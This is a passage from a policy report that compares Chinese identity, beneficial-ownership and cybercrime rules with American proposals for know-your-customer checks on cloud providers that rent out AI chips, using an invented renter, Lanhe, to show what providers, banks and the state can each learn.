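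The cases prove that people buy and sell verified accounts in bulk despite the checks and fines. We can't tell from police statistics, however large, how common this is among cloud customers. That would require drawing a random sample of cloud accounts and establishing who controls each one.

Research on microblogs and phones partly explains why real-name registration can fail to identify users. Lee and Liu (2016) quote an earlier study that found the registration system at Sina, the microblogging company, "full of loopholes" that left plenty of room for false identities. China's three main mobile operators complained that they had too many users to register properly. Lee and Liu also point to the cost of the checks and to a conflict of interest, since a company that checks strictly may drive away its own customers.

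The complaint about cost is weaker for cloud companies today. They have far fewer customers than a phone network, those customers pay, and companies like Alipay have already done much of the identity checking. The conflict of interest remains, especially in resale. A provider that insists on knowing a reseller's final users may lose a large order to a competitor that doesn't ask, and Article 21 gives neither provider a reason to be stricter than the other.

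### Would a Western scheme do better?

American and European providers would also face false papers, resellers and people willing to lend their names. These might be harder to deal with than in China, because the people evading the check would have different aims. In China the typical buyer of a borrowed name seems to be a swindler, who needs many cheap accounts and can tolerate losing them. A scheme meant to support chip export controls would have to stop companies that want one very large account, need to keep it for months and, as Tim Fist points out, can afford shell companies.

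A second difficulty is that users can avoid a name check by switching to a foreign service, though China largely prevents this. Lee and Liu write that South Korea gave up its real-name rule for websites partly because it was hard to enforce. YouTube, for instance, had redirected Korean users to its international site, where the rule did not apply. They think China avoids this problem because it blocks most popular foreign platforms. The United States has no such barrier, so a customer who disliked an American check could try a provider in another country, if that provider had enough suitable chips.

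However, a front company with no staff, product or history is easier to notice when it is negotiating for thousands of chips than when it is one of millions of small accounts. A provider could also investigate its fifty largest customers thoroughly, visiting their offices if necessary, but could not do this for every customer. A scheme with a threshold, such as Egan and Heim's, therefore has an advantage over a rule that requires the same information from every customer.

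The American texts also pay more attention to what happens after sign-up. The Commerce Department's draft would have providers record internet addresses, which can mislead but, unlike a name, are evidence about the person using the account and not just its holder. The draft's duties for foreign resellers go further than Article 21, but they too leave the final users' names with the reseller. A reseller with good paperwork and careless staff could go unnoticed until somebody inspected it.

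China is stricter with people who lend their names. Article 31 makes them liable even if they earned nothing, while the American draft places its identity duties on providers and resellers. Article 12 may be the most useful model for resale. It requires a risk assessment for buyers and a report of the final user's name to the original supplier. Either country could adapt it to large blocks of AI chips, which have fewer buyers to register than SIM cards do.

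## Is the owner behind a corporate customer known?

A company can pass a cloud provider's checks with a genuine licence and its own staff using the account, and still belong to somebody the provider would refuse to serve. The account correctly identifies the company, but not the person who decides how the company uses the chips.

American export controls have run into the same problem. The Entity List used to restrict only the organisations it named, so a listed company's unlisted subsidiary could go on buying. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year* calls this a loophole. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed it with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any entity owned at least 50%, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities. Six weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule until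 9 November 2026. Under such a rule, a seller has to know who owns the customer as well as check the customer's name against a list. Without such a rule, the seller may be free to serve the subsidiary, but a government that wants to know where the computing goes still has to identify the parent.

### What the law asks of banks but not of cloud companies

Article 15 of the Anti-Fraud Law requires both banks and payment companies to identify beneficial owners. To help them, Article 17 requires the authorities that register companies to verify applicants' identities, inspect companies they suspect of false registration, and share information when they revoke a registration. These authorities must also "provide convenience" to banks and payment companies identifying beneficial owners. The financial, telecom, market and tax authorities, among others, must set up a system that lets banks check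 information about company accounts online.

Article 21, which covers cloud companies, does not mention owners. This looks like a deliberate omission rather than an oversight, because the National People's Congress used the term "beneficial owners" twice in the preceding chapter of the same law.

The article's words "real identity" refer to the user, which is the company that signs the agreement, so they don't require a provider to identify the company's owner. Article 6 provides slightly more basis for asking about owners. It requires internet companies to set up internal controls against fraud and assess the fraud risk of new lines of business, and a cautious provider could ask about owners as part of that work, though it doesn't have to.

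The omission makes sense in a law against fraud. Fraudsters eventually have to move money through a bank or payment account, so that is a good place to check who is behind a company. The same check is poorly suited to tracking who uses AI chips, because the bank sees only a transfer to a cloud company, which could be paying for an online shop or a training run.

Two years later, the National People's Congress' *Anti-Money Laundering Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) made much the same distinction. It has been in force since 1 January 2025. Under Article 29, due diligence includes identifying the beneficial owner and taking reasonable steps to verify who that is. The duty applies to financial institutions, payment companies and a few other trades, such as estate agents, dealers in precious metals, and law and accounting firms that handle certain transactions. A regulation for financial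 institutions by the People's Bank of China and two other regulators (2025) uses the phrase "know your customer" (了解你的客户).

Cloud companies are not on the law's list, but its last item lets the central bank and other departments add other kinds of business based on their money-laundering risk. The government could therefore add cloud companies without a new statute, though it would have to justify this by the risk of money laundering, not the risks of AI.

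China's Anti-Money Laundering Law may already require a cloud company to stop serving a customer because of who controls it. Article 40 covers people and organisations that the authorities have listed for terrorism, under UN sanctions, or as a serious money-laundering risk. When the authorities require it, everyone must stop providing "financial and other services" to them and to any organisation they directly or indirectly control. The wording seems broad enough to include computing. A company outside the regulated trades that fails to comply can be fined up to RMB 200,000 (about $29,000) in a serious case. But Article 41 requires only financial institutions to obtain the lists and screen their customers, and the law gives a cloud company no special means of finding out who controls a customer.

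### The register of beneficial owners

China collects the names of companies' owners. The State Council's company registration rules of July 2021 required businesses to file them, according to Conventus Law, a legal news site. The People's Bank of China and the market regulator set out the details in joint measures, *受益所有人信息管理办法* (2024), which took effect on 1 November 2024. China also faced international pressure. Li Xiaoou (2024), a law professor in Beijing, writes in *欧盟受益所有权制度的治理方案、局限及镜鉴* that China fell short on ownership transparency in a review by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering.

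Companies, partnerships and branches of foreign companies must file. A natural person counts as a beneficial owner on any of these grounds:

- they ultimately hold 25% or more of the shares or partnership interests, directly or through other companies;
- they hold less than that, but ultimately have 25% or more of the profits or votes;
- they hold less than 25% of the shares but actually control the business, alone or with others.

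If nobody qualifies, the company files the person who runs it from day to day, so the register may show only a manager.

A company files each owner's name, sex, nationality, date of birth, address, contact details and identity document number, along with the kind of ownership and when it began. New companies file when they register and must report changes within 30 days. Companies that already existed had until 1 November 2025 to file.

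The official filing guide, *受益所有人信息备案指南* (2024), works through a case with several layers. Company A belongs 30% to one individual and 70% to Company B. A second individual owns 20% of B directly and also half of Company C, which in turn owns half of B. That person's share of A is:

(50% × 50% × 70%) + (20% × 70%) = 17.5% + 14% = 31.5%

The second individual is therefore a beneficial owner of A without being one of its shareholders. In other cases in the guide, the person in control holds no shares. In one, a woman holds 70% of a company, but her child runs it through her. In another, somebody holds 70% under an agreement that gives the votes and profits to someone else. The company must report both the named shareholder and the person in control.

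One of the register's two large gaps is an exemption for small companies. A company with registered capital of up to RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million) can skip the filing if all its shareholders are individuals and it promises that nobody else controls it or profits from it. If the promise is true, little information is lost, because the ordinary company register already lists the owners as shareholders. But a front company could make the promise falsely.

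Companies that the state wholly owns or controls are the other gap. Since no individual owns the state's shares, these companies name their legal representative as the "beneficial owner" in their filings, and a cloud provider usually has that person's name already.

The penalties are also light. A company that refuses to correct a false entry faces a fine of up to RMB 50,000 (about $7,400), a small sum for anyone who can afford to rent hundreds of AI chips.

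### Who may search it

A cloud company can't search the register for its own purposes. Article 12 of the measures opens it to state bodies that need it for their duties, and to financial institutions and other regulated businesses when they are meeting their anti-money-laundering obligations. All of them must keep what they find confidential. In a Q&A on the measures, the central bank contrasts this with Britain, where anyone may look up a company's beneficial owners, and says that China chose the more cautious approach.

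When a customer verifies through a corporate Alipay account, Alibaba Cloud learns that the account is genuine but not who owns the company. Alipay, as a payment company, has to identify the owners of its corporate customers, but the central bank's rules, *金融机构客户受益所有人识别管理办法* (2025), require it to keep the information confidential, and Article 7 of the Anti-Money Laundering Law forbids passing it to anyone except as the law provides.

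The provider can use the public company register, which shows the legal representative and the main shareholders of record. If a shareholder is another Chinese company, the provider can look that up too, and so on up the chain. This would be enough for the 31.5% calculation above. It would not reveal the child behind the mother or the person behind the nominee, and the search may end at a foreign shareholder whose home register is closed.

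A provider negotiating a large contract could also ask the customer who its owners are, but it would have to take much of the answer on trust.

### An invented example

Suppose Lanhe, an invented company in Hangzhou, rents 500 AI chips from a Chinese cloud provider. Lanhe's legal representative is Ms Chen, an employee who owns no shares. Its only shareholder is a second company, Hengdu, whose only registered shareholder is Mr Sun. Under a private agreement, Mr Sun holds the shares for Ms Wei, who takes the profits and makes the decisions.

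Lanhe answers every question truthfully and passes the provider's check within a few minutes, after Ms Chen scans her face. If she is away, another employee can complete Alibaba Cloud's bank deposit procedure instead.

| | Cloud provider | Lanhe's bank | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanhe and Ms Chen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hengdu and Mr Sun | Only if it searches the public register | Yes, if it does its job | Yes |
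| Ms Wei | Only if somebody tells it | It must try to find her | Yes, if Lanhe filed truthfully |
| The 500 chips | Yes | No, only the payment | Only if it gets the provider's records |

The bank in the table is the one where Lanhe keeps its account. The provider's own bank, which receives the money, must know who owns the provider but does not normally investigate the owners of everyone who pays the provider.

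Lanhe's bank has a fair chance of finding Ms Wei. Since 20 January 2026, the central bank's rules have barred banks from relying on the register alone and required them to understand who owns and controls the customer, using documents such as its articles of association and shareholder list. If banks find nominee shareholdings or circular ownership, they must take extra steps, which can include asking for the nominee agreement, visiting the company, or lowering the ownership threshold from 25% to 10%. A bank that does no real checking can be fined up to RMB 2 million (about $294,000).

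If the bank finds Ms Wei but Lanhe has registered only Mr Sun, it must talk to Lanhe and report a serious discrepancy within 30 working days of finding it. This should make the register more accurate over time. But the bank may keep serving Lanhe in the meantime if it has the risk under control. Its report also goes to the central bank, not to the cloud provider. Banks had six months to bring their riskier existing customers up to the new standard, and they have until January 2028 for the rest.

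If Ms Wei and Mr Sun keep their agreement secret, the bank may well fail to identify her too. The state would then have only Mr Sun's name until an investigator found the agreement.

### Could the state join the records?

One possible reply is that the provider doesn't need to know about Ms Wei as long as the state does. Chinese records are unusually easy to link. Lanhe's cloud account includes its unified social credit code. An official could look up that code in the ownership register, find Ms Wei's identity number, and search for every other company filed under it. The official could then use those companies' codes to find their cloud accounts.

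Such a search could reveal how many chips one person controls across several providers. If Ms Wei controlled four companies like Lanhe, each renting 500 chips from a different provider, each provider would see an ordinary customer with 500 chips. Only a search by owner would show that she had 2,000. Egan and Heim worried about customers who split a project to stay under a threshold, and a register of owners would be a strong defence against this.

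The law sets some limits on combining these records. Under Article 7 of the Anti-Money Laundering Law, anti-money-laundering authorities may use the customer data they obtain through that work only for supervision and administrative investigations in the same field, and courts and prosecutors may use it only in related criminal cases. The register is more open to officials, because any state body may request an owner's details when its duties require them. MIIT could therefore probably ask who owns Lanhe, but would have more difficulty getting the information Lanhe's bank had collected.

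The reply is a good one for investigations, but much weaker for stopping the wrong customer from getting the chips. An official needs a reason to look, and neither the register's rules nor the Anti-Money Laundering Law requires anyone to run this search on cloud customers. The provider has to decide whether to serve Lanhe when the order arrives, and it can't see the entry about Ms Wei. If the state found her later, Lanhe might already have finished training its model.

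### Owners in the Western proposals

Both the Commerce Department's draft and Egan and Heim's scheme would require the provider to identify Ms Wei as well as Lanhe, because she has "substantial control". China's definition of a beneficial owner is at least as broad as the American one, since it also counts people with a quarter of the profits. China therefore already has a suitable definition, a national register and a duty on banks to check it. But unlike the proposals, its rules don't connect any of this to the sale of computing.

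Requiring corporate customers to name their owners might be fairly easy. Egan and Heim expected American customers to have little trouble doing so, because they would already have the information ready for their banks. The same is true of Chinese companies. Verifying the answer, as the proposals would require providers to do, is harder. An American provider could miss a secret nominee agreement just as a Chinese bank could.

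For state-owned customers, asking for the parent company, as the remote-access rule does, works better than asking for the beneficial owner. If a state-owned arms manufacturer set up a subsidiary to rent chips, a Chinese bank could record the subsidiary's legal representative as its beneficial owner and still comply with the rules. A foreign official would learn much more from the manufacturer's name, which the public register may well show.

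Some Chinese providers may have to ask about ownership anyway, because of American law. A January 2026 rule eased exports of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security will consider a licence case by case only if the exporter certifies that the Chinese recipient has "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The exporter must also list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in any of them, so the list would include all of a Chinese cloud company's domestic customers.

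According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the required information includes users' legal names, addresses, "ownership/affiliations" and any intermediaries. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that, under the rule, cloud companies and data centres that rent out the chips are expected to keep blacklisted organisations from getting access that way.

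A Chinese cloud company that wants H200s on these terms therefore has to find out more about its customers than Article 21 requires. The condition doesn't cover Chinese-made chips or chips a company already had. It also doesn't give the company access to the ownership register, so the company would have to answer the Americans' questions using the public register and what its customers chose to tell it.

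## Is the purpose of the computing known?

A provider can know a customer's name and owners without knowing whether the customer is running an online shop or training an AI model. The customer could declare its purpose, or somebody could verify that purpose against other evidence. A provider may also detect misuse after the work has started, but a provider that finds and blocks a fraudulent website on its servers still doesn't know what its other customers are doing.

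Suppose Lanhe, the invented company with 500 rented chips, is training a model for its own use. The table lists the Chinese rules that come closest to requiring disclosure of what the chips are for.

| Rule | What it covers | How purpose or misuse comes to light | What it would reveal about Lanhe's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICP filing | Public websites | The site's owner declares it and officials partly check it | Nothing |
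| Draft cybercrime law, Article 13 | Lines, hosting, space rental "and other services" | The customer declares a "scope of use" | Perhaps a general description |
| Anti-Fraud Law, Article 23 | Mobile apps | The company that packages or distributes the app verifies it | Nothing |
| Anti-Fraud Law, Article 25 | Support for fraud | The provider monitors for it | Nothing, unless there were signs of fraud |
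| Draft cybercrime law, Article 19 | Knowing help to offenders | The provider already knows of the offence | Nothing |
| Draft cybercrime law, Article 39 | Illegal content, attacks and similar abuse | The provider monitors for it | Nothing, unless there were signs of such abuse |

### What a website owner declares

The ICP filing is China's most established declaration of purpose for customers who rent servers. It comes from the State Council's basic rules for online services, the *互联网信息服务管理办法* (2000, revised 2011). These rules define an internet information service as providing information to users over the internet, and they require a licence for commercial services and a filing for non-commercial ones.

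*备案信息填写具体要求*, a guide on the Chinese site of Microsoft's cloud service Azure, explains how to fill in the form. Applicants give their organisation's name, type, registration number and address, and name a person responsible for it. They also give the website's name, manager, home page, domain, server location and "service content". If they tick "other" for the content, they have to explain what it is.

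According to the same guide, some provinces ask for more. Jiangsu asks individuals to describe what their site will contain, and Sichuan asks for a signed explanation of the site's use if the site's name doesn't match the organisation's. Guangdong requires individuals with more than five sites, and organisations with more than 31, to submit a full plan covering content, staff, funding and security. Guangdong's threshold is based on the number of websites, not computing power.

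Officials and hosting companies check some of what a website's owner files. According to Alibaba Cloud, MIIT reviews the site's name and content and whether its administrator exists. Under MIIT's filing measures, a hosting company may not submit a filing that it knows or should know is false, or connect a site that has no filing. News, medical and several other kinds of site first need approval from another authority. An owner who offers services beyond those in the filing faces a fine of RMB 5,000 to 10,000 (about $735 to $1,470), and the authorities close the site if the owner refuses to correct this. These checks are feasible because websites are public, so officials can open them and compare them with the filings.

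A private training job has no website to check. Alibaba Cloud explains that a customer who only buys a server needs no filing, because the duty arises when a domain name points to a mainland server and a web service is running on it. Microsoft also ties the filing to domain names. MIIT's measures are slightly broader, since they include sites that visitors can reach only through an IP address. Lanhe's training wouldn't need a site, and even if its engineers followed the training on a password-protected web page, they would not be offering the public, shared information that the State Council's definition of a non-commercial service requires.

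The filing system also doesn't suit short rentals. Alibaba Cloud does not accept pay-as-you-go servers for a filing. It requires a server with public bandwidth and a subscription totalling more than three months.

The state may learn much more if the developer later offers the model to the public. Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide to registering algorithms and AI models, says that a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. For the algorithm filing, the operator reports the service's form, its field of application, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service. This duty falls on the operator of the AI service, not on the company that rented out the chips. It arises from offering the service, so on that wording a company that trains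 a model and keeps it to itself has nothing to file, however much computing it used.

### "Scope of use" in the draft cybercrime law

The draft cybercrime law, which Nie expects the legislature to pass by late 2027, could extend declarations of purpose beyond websites. Article 13 would require customers to register their true identity, the installation address and the "scope of use" (使用范围) when they sign up for network access, domain registration, server hosting, space rental, content distribution, app distribution "and other services" (等服务), or open a network or phone line.

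The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026) describes the declaration requirement in Article 13 as a duty on service providers. But the Chinese verb, 办理, more naturally means signing up for a service, as it does in Article 12, which requires people to give their true identity when they sign up for messaging. Article 13 therefore seems to require the declaration from the customer.

It's less clear whether cloud customers would have to make one. Digital Policy Alert counts cloud computing among the affected activities, and the words "and other services" could cover it. Renting a virtual server is also much like renting space on a physical one, and the Anti-Fraud Law lists both in the same item.

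On the other hand, the violations Article 13 lists all concern network and phone lines, such as renting a line to somebody else or moving it to another address without updating the registration. An installation address makes little sense for a virtual machine. The ministry names cloud services elsewhere in the draft, so it may have left them out here deliberately. A cautious cloud company might add a question to its sign-up form anyway, but the text doesn't clearly require one.

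The draft also does not define "scope of use", which could refer to the premises, the group of users or the purpose. Article 37 suggests one of the first two meanings, at least for lines, because it would require telecom companies to detect customers who change a line's installation address or "scope of network service" without permission. If the phrase does cover purpose, a company training a large model might only need to answer "internal research".

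The sanctions for a misleading answer are weak too. Article 13 requires the customer's identity to be "true" but does not explicitly require the same of the scope of use. Under Article 57, the police could fine people who disrupt real-name registration by breaching Article 13, and giving a false scope might count. But Article 60, which sets the penalties for providers that neglect identity checks, does not cite Article 13. The repeated checks in Article 16 cover only identity. If a customer registered for "website hosting" and then trained a model, these articles would not require the provider to ask again about the scope of use.

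The draft does not require customers to declare AI training or the number of chips. Implementing rules could make the declaration more useful by adding a box for each, which would give the provider roughly the general statement of purpose that Egan and Heim wanted from large customers.

### Where Chinese law verifies a purpose

Article 23 of the National People's Congress' Anti-Fraud Law requires a company that packages or distributes mobile apps to verify the identity of each app's developer and operator. The company must also verify the app's "functions and purposes" rather than just collect a declaration of them. It has the app, so it can test whether the app does what the developer described.

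Article 21 gives cloud companies no such duty, and they would find it harder to carry out. When a customer orders chips for training, the model doesn't exist yet. Much the same equipment and software could produce a translation tool or a model that writes malicious code. The provider could test the finished model only if the customer handed it over, and by then the customer would already have used the chips.

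The Anti-Fraud Law's rules for SIM cards in connected devices instead restrict what each card can be used for. Article 11 of the draft cybercrime law would also penalise customers who use such cards for anything other than their designated purpose, such as registering online accounts. The restriction works because a card in a device such as an electricity meter has a narrow job. A cloud company could imitate this to some extent by renting out chips without the fast connections that large training runs need, but customers pay for AI chips partly because the chips can do many kinds of work.

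Article 25 of the draft law also requires anyone authorised to probe a network for security flaws to tell the police at least five working days beforehand. A similar notice for large training runs would therefore be a familiar kind of rule in China, but the ministry has not proposed one in this draft.

### Watching for fraud, illegal content and attacks

Chinese law requires much more of providers once there are signs of wrongdoing. Article 25 of the Anti-Fraud Law imposes a duty of "reasonable care" to watch for services being used to support fraud. It doesn't mention the cloud by name, but it covers "any other network resource related service", which probably includes the cloud. Under Article 26, an internet company that finds signs of fraud must report them to the police or another responsible department.

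The law doesn't define how much care is reasonable, but it does specify that companies should look for fraud. Article 25 gives a provider no reason to question an order for several thousand chips merely because it is large. The provider could investigate if an unusually large order from a newly registered company looked suspicious for another reason, such as a doubtful payment.

Article 19 of the draft cybercrime law refers to renting out AI chips more directly than Article 21 of the Anti-Fraud Law. It would ban anyone from supplying cloud computing, or "pooling and leasing of computing power" (算力归集和租赁), to people they know are using networks to break the law. Under Article 59, offenders could be fined up to ten times their gains. If they gained less than RMB 50,000, the fine could still reach RMB 500,000 (about $74,000). In serious cases, the police could detain them for up to 15 days.

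The draft's ban could deter a provider that knows what a criminal customer is doing but wants to keep the business. It doesn't require the provider to find out. The ban applies to those who "clearly know" (明知), whereas MIIT's filing measures also cover a host that should have known a filing was false. The customer must also be breaking the law through a network, and the draft doesn't make training a large model an offence in itself.

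The duty to look comes from Article 39. Companies that offer server hosting, space rental or cloud services would have to detect, block and deal with:

- illegal information, websites and apps;
- denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic;
- malicious code and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers;
- illegally established virtual private networks, which can carry users past the state's internet filters.

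Much of this leaves traces that a provider can see from outside the customer's machines, such as a public page or a burst of traffic. A training run may leave none, because most of its traffic passes between the rented chips.

Under Article 5 of the draft law, a company's duties should match its type of service, the scale of its business and its capabilities. A large cloud company would therefore have to do more than a small one, but neither would have to watch its largest customers more closely than the rest. CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that network operators would have to put a dedicated unit or person in charge of preventing cybercrime, keep records of attacks and report promptly to the police.

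Article 42 would require providers of AI services to detect and block users who commit crimes with those services or generate malicious code in bulk, keep records, and report to the authorities. This is close to one Western concern about powerful models, but it covers people who use a finished model. A company that rents out chips and also sells access to a model would clearly have these duties for the model. Merely renting chips to an AI developer probably wouldn't make a company an AI service provider.

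A provider may also learn of misuse from someone it has harmed. *云服务商的侵权责任认定探析*, an article on the website of the law firm Guantao, discusses what it calls China's first infringement case over a cloud server. In August 2015, players told the game company Locojoy that a website was offering an altered version of its mobile game. Locojoy searched the domain and filing records but found no information about the site's operator. It traced the game's content to Alibaba Cloud's servers and complained to Alibaba that October. The dispute went to court, and the appeal court changed the first court's judgment.

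Locojoy found the copy because players could download it. If a customer privately trained a model with dangerous abilities, outsiders might not notice, so a provider that waited for complaints could learn nothing until somebody used the model to cause harm.

### Who has to record how much computing a customer uses?

Providers already know what computing they supply, because they bill for it. In a 2025 contract for AI computing services, a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen rented GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI work, from a Beijing company for one month. An annex lists the computing supplied and its price. The clause describing the service covers the chips, bandwidth, storage and maintenance, but not the research they are for.

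A provider could use such records and the formula given earlier to estimate roughly how much computing a training run used, without opening any customer files. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, working at 40% of its top speed, does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. At that rate, reaching the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days. Lanhe's 500 chips would take about 19 months.

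Neither Article 21 of the Anti-Fraud Law nor MIIT's filing measures require a cloud provider to find out what a customer's computing is for. The draft cybercrime law also sets no computing threshold and doesn't require reports of training runs. A duty to record or report computing could still exist elsewhere in Chinese regulation, such as in a licence condition, a narrower industry rule or the forms that developers fill in to register a model.

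Chinese authorities do collect data about other resources that providers allocate. The Ministry of Information Industry's *互联网IP地址备案管理办法* (2005) requires organisations that allocate internet addresses to report information about them to a national database. But the number of addresses is a poor measure of computing power, since a server full of AI chips may need no more addresses than a server that hosts a blog.

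Shanghai offers AI developers subsidies, which give them a reason to tell the city what they are doing. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) invites applications for "compute vouchers", which subsidise renting AI computing to develop or use large models and AI agents. The provider must not be affiliated with the renter. The renter can apply directly, or the provider can apply through the city's platform for allocating AI computing.

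Officials deciding on a subsidy have good reason to ask how much computing the applicant rented and what for. The scheme could therefore give the city better information about some training projects than real-name registration does. But it is voluntary, so a developer who wants to hide a project can pay the full price instead.

The same commission also monitors data centres' electricity use. *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2025年度“模塑申城”工程服务商推荐目录申报工作的通知* (2025) required providers applying to join its list of recommended AI computing suppliers to connect their Shanghai data centres to the city's energy-efficiency platform. Energy data for a whole data centre may show that it is busy, but not which customer is using the power or whether that customer is training a model.

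### Would a Western provider know more?

A Western provider would know more about the size of the job, but not necessarily much more about its purpose. The American texts also rely mostly on thresholds and on what customers declare, and Egan and Heim admit that a declared purpose is hard to verify. A weather model and a language model can use the same number of chips for the same number of weeks, so a provider can't use a threshold to tell them apart.

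Confidentiality also limits what providers in China can learn about a customer's computing. MIIT's data-centre guidance forbids operators to use customers' data without permission, so a provider can't freely read training files to find out what a model is for. Some providers would not regard this as their job anyway. PPIO, a Chinese company that sells cloud servers and access to AI models, describes itself in its *用户协议* (user agreement, 2025) as a "neutral technical service provider".

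A provider can ask for evidence of a job's purpose without reading the customer's data. Before approving an unusually large order, it could request a research plan, speak to the engineers or ask who is funding the work. This would take time, and a determined customer could prepare a convincing story, but banks face the same problem when they ask a business where its money comes from. The Western thresholds would at least identify the customers whose answers are worth checking. China could set such a threshold using its providers' existing billing records. Officials would then know that Lanhe was running a large job under its own name, but would still need other evidence of the model's purpose.

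## Who holds the identity records, and who can rely on them?

Lanhe, the hypothetical company with 500 rented chips, has left information with its cloud provider, its bank and the state. Only the provider's file connects a name to the chips, so how much Chinese officials can learn about who rents computing depends largely on how easily they can get such files. A foreign government would also have to decide whether to believe them.

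### What the provider has to keep

The identity provisions in the Cybersecurity Law and the Anti-Fraud Law require a provider to obtain a customer's identity information but set no retention period for it. For network logs, Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, requires operators to record "network operational status and cybersecurity incidents" and to keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

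The article is about protecting networks from attack. It lists logs alongside virus protection and backups but doesn't specify what a log must contain. A record of who signed in, when and from which IP address could help an investigator find the person behind a borrowed name, but an operator could argue that a less detailed log satisfies the law.

Six months is also short compared with a long training run. Lanhe would need about 19 months to reach the European Union's threshold with its 500 chips, and by then its provider could have deleted the logs for the first 13. The provider would probably keep the bills longer, because it needs them for its accounts. The Commerce Department's proposed rule is stricter on this point, because its two-year retention period starts only when the account closes or falls out of use.

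### How officials can get the file

Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law obliges network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies when those agencies protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must be acting "in accordance with law", so other statutes may limit what they can demand. Article 30 itself doesn't mention a court order, exempt any kind of record or require anyone to tell the customer. It gives a cloud company little basis for refusing a request for Lanhe's file.

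Article 26 of the Anti-Fraud Law repeats the duty for fraud cases, requiring internet companies to help "in a timely manner" when police collect evidence. It also requires companies to pass on signs of fraud, and the department that receives a tip-off must tell the company the outcome. Article 5 requires everyone involved to keep confidential the trade secrets and personal information they learn.

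Under Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law, the internet regulator and other departments may use information they obtain while carrying out their cybersecurity duties only for "the needs of safeguarding cybersecurity". This limit also applies to the police when they carry out such duties, but it probably doesn't cover evidence they gather in an ordinary criminal investigation.

Read strictly, Article 32 would stop a regulator from using its cybersecurity inspections to compile a list of the country's largest renters of AI chips for AI policy. But the 2025 amendments weakened that reading, because Article 20 now commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and security supervision of AI. A regulator could argue that knowing who trains large models is part of cybersecurity.

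The draft cybercrime law would require network operators to give the police and state security agencies more help. Its Article 51 covers "technical interfaces, decryption" and other help, both for the purposes already in Article 30 and for preventing and investigating terrorism. The Ministry of Public Security would work out the details with other departments. The draft doesn't specify whether an interface means a permanent connection through which officers search a company's records themselves or just an agreed format for answering requests. It also doesn't cover what happens when only the customer holds the decryption key, as with some confidential computing.

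A company that refused to help could be fined up to RMB 5 million and lose its licence. Human Rights Watch objects that these powers are too broad. The objection seems to have some merit here, because the ministry whose officers would use the powers would also lead the drafting of the detailed requirements.

### The monitoring systems that data centres must run

Officials may not always need to ask for the records. MIIT requires data-centre and internet access companies to run "information security management systems", and has written technical standards for them. USITO's *MIIT Regulates Internet Information Security Management Systems*, a summary by an American technology trade group in Beijing, names two of these standards, YD/T 2248-2015 for the technical requirements and YD/T 2405-2015 for the interface. The ministry's measures cite the Anti-Terrorism Law, the National Security Law and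 the 2012 decision that began real-name registration.

Cloud services have their own interface standard, *YD/T 3214-2017*, which covers "Internet resource collaboration", the licence category for cloud business. *YD/T 2406-2017* sets out how to test the data-centre systems and their interface. It replaced a 2012 version, so the ministry was already testing such systems, or planning to, before the Cybersecurity Law existed.

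The catalogue entry for the test standard describes it as "recommended", but a company that wants to open a data centre can't treat the system itself as optional. According to a guide to the industry by the law firm Zhong Lun (2023), bodies designated by MIIT test four things:

- the system for website, network address and domain filings;
- the platform that manages access resources;
- the information security management system;
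- the safe running of the machine room.

Since 2019 a company has been able to get its licence before taking these tests, but it must pass them before it starts serving customers. It must pass them again if it adds a machine room or expands into a new area.

It is unclear whether operators must send customers' names, ID numbers and network addresses to the regulator, MIIT, continuously or only when it asks. The titles of the standards suggest that operators' systems can exchange data with MIIT's, but such a connection would work for either. With a continuous feed, MIIT would already have something like a national list of cloud customers. If operators report only on request, an official has to know which company to ask, and perhaps which customer to ask about.

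Website owners routinely file their identity with MIIT, so there is no such doubt about them. On the form described in Microsoft's filing guide, they also name their "investor or superior body". This is the closest any of these procedures comes to an ownership question, though owners give only one name and the form doesn't define "investor". Lanhe has no website on its rented machines, so whether MIIT already has its name depends on the monitoring system.

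### Where Chinese officials see more, and where they don't

In the American proposals the provider usually keeps the customer's file, and the government receives yearly certifications or reports on particular customers.

| | China | Commerce Department's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name | In the provider's file; police can demand it, and MIIT may receive it | In the provider's file, for foreign customers |
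| Website owner's identity | Filed with MIIT | No filing |
| Access records | At least six months of network logs | Until two years after the account closes or is last used |
| Beneficial owner | In the state's register, outside the provider's file | In the provider's file, for foreign customers |
| Large training run | No report under the statutes compared here | Report within 15 days, if the customer is foreign |

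Chinese police can probably obtain almost anything a provider knows about a customer they already suspect. American investigators can also demand records, but the proposed rule would not connect them to providers' systems or create a central list of names. The Chinese state can also combine a provider's records with more information, because a company's code can be used to find it in the ownership register.

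The American design may be better at alerting the government to a large customer whom nobody suspects. In its data-centre guidance, MIIT asks companies that supply computing to monitor its use in real time, and to adjust or cut off the supply when they find something abnormal. It doesn't ask them to report that use to the ministry, though the guidance does provide for reports to the telecom authorities about security incidents that the operator caused, such as a leak of customers' data. Lanhe's provider could therefore watch all 500 chips run at full speed for a year and have nothing to report under the guidance. Under the American draft, the government would learn from a report that a foreign customer was training a large enough model, even if no investigator had thought to ask.

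Officials also can't get information from the provider that it never collected. If Alibaba Cloud didn't ask what a model was for, police can't find out by asking the company, although the decryption power in the draft might let them look at the customer's data themselves.

### The Alibaba Cloud leak

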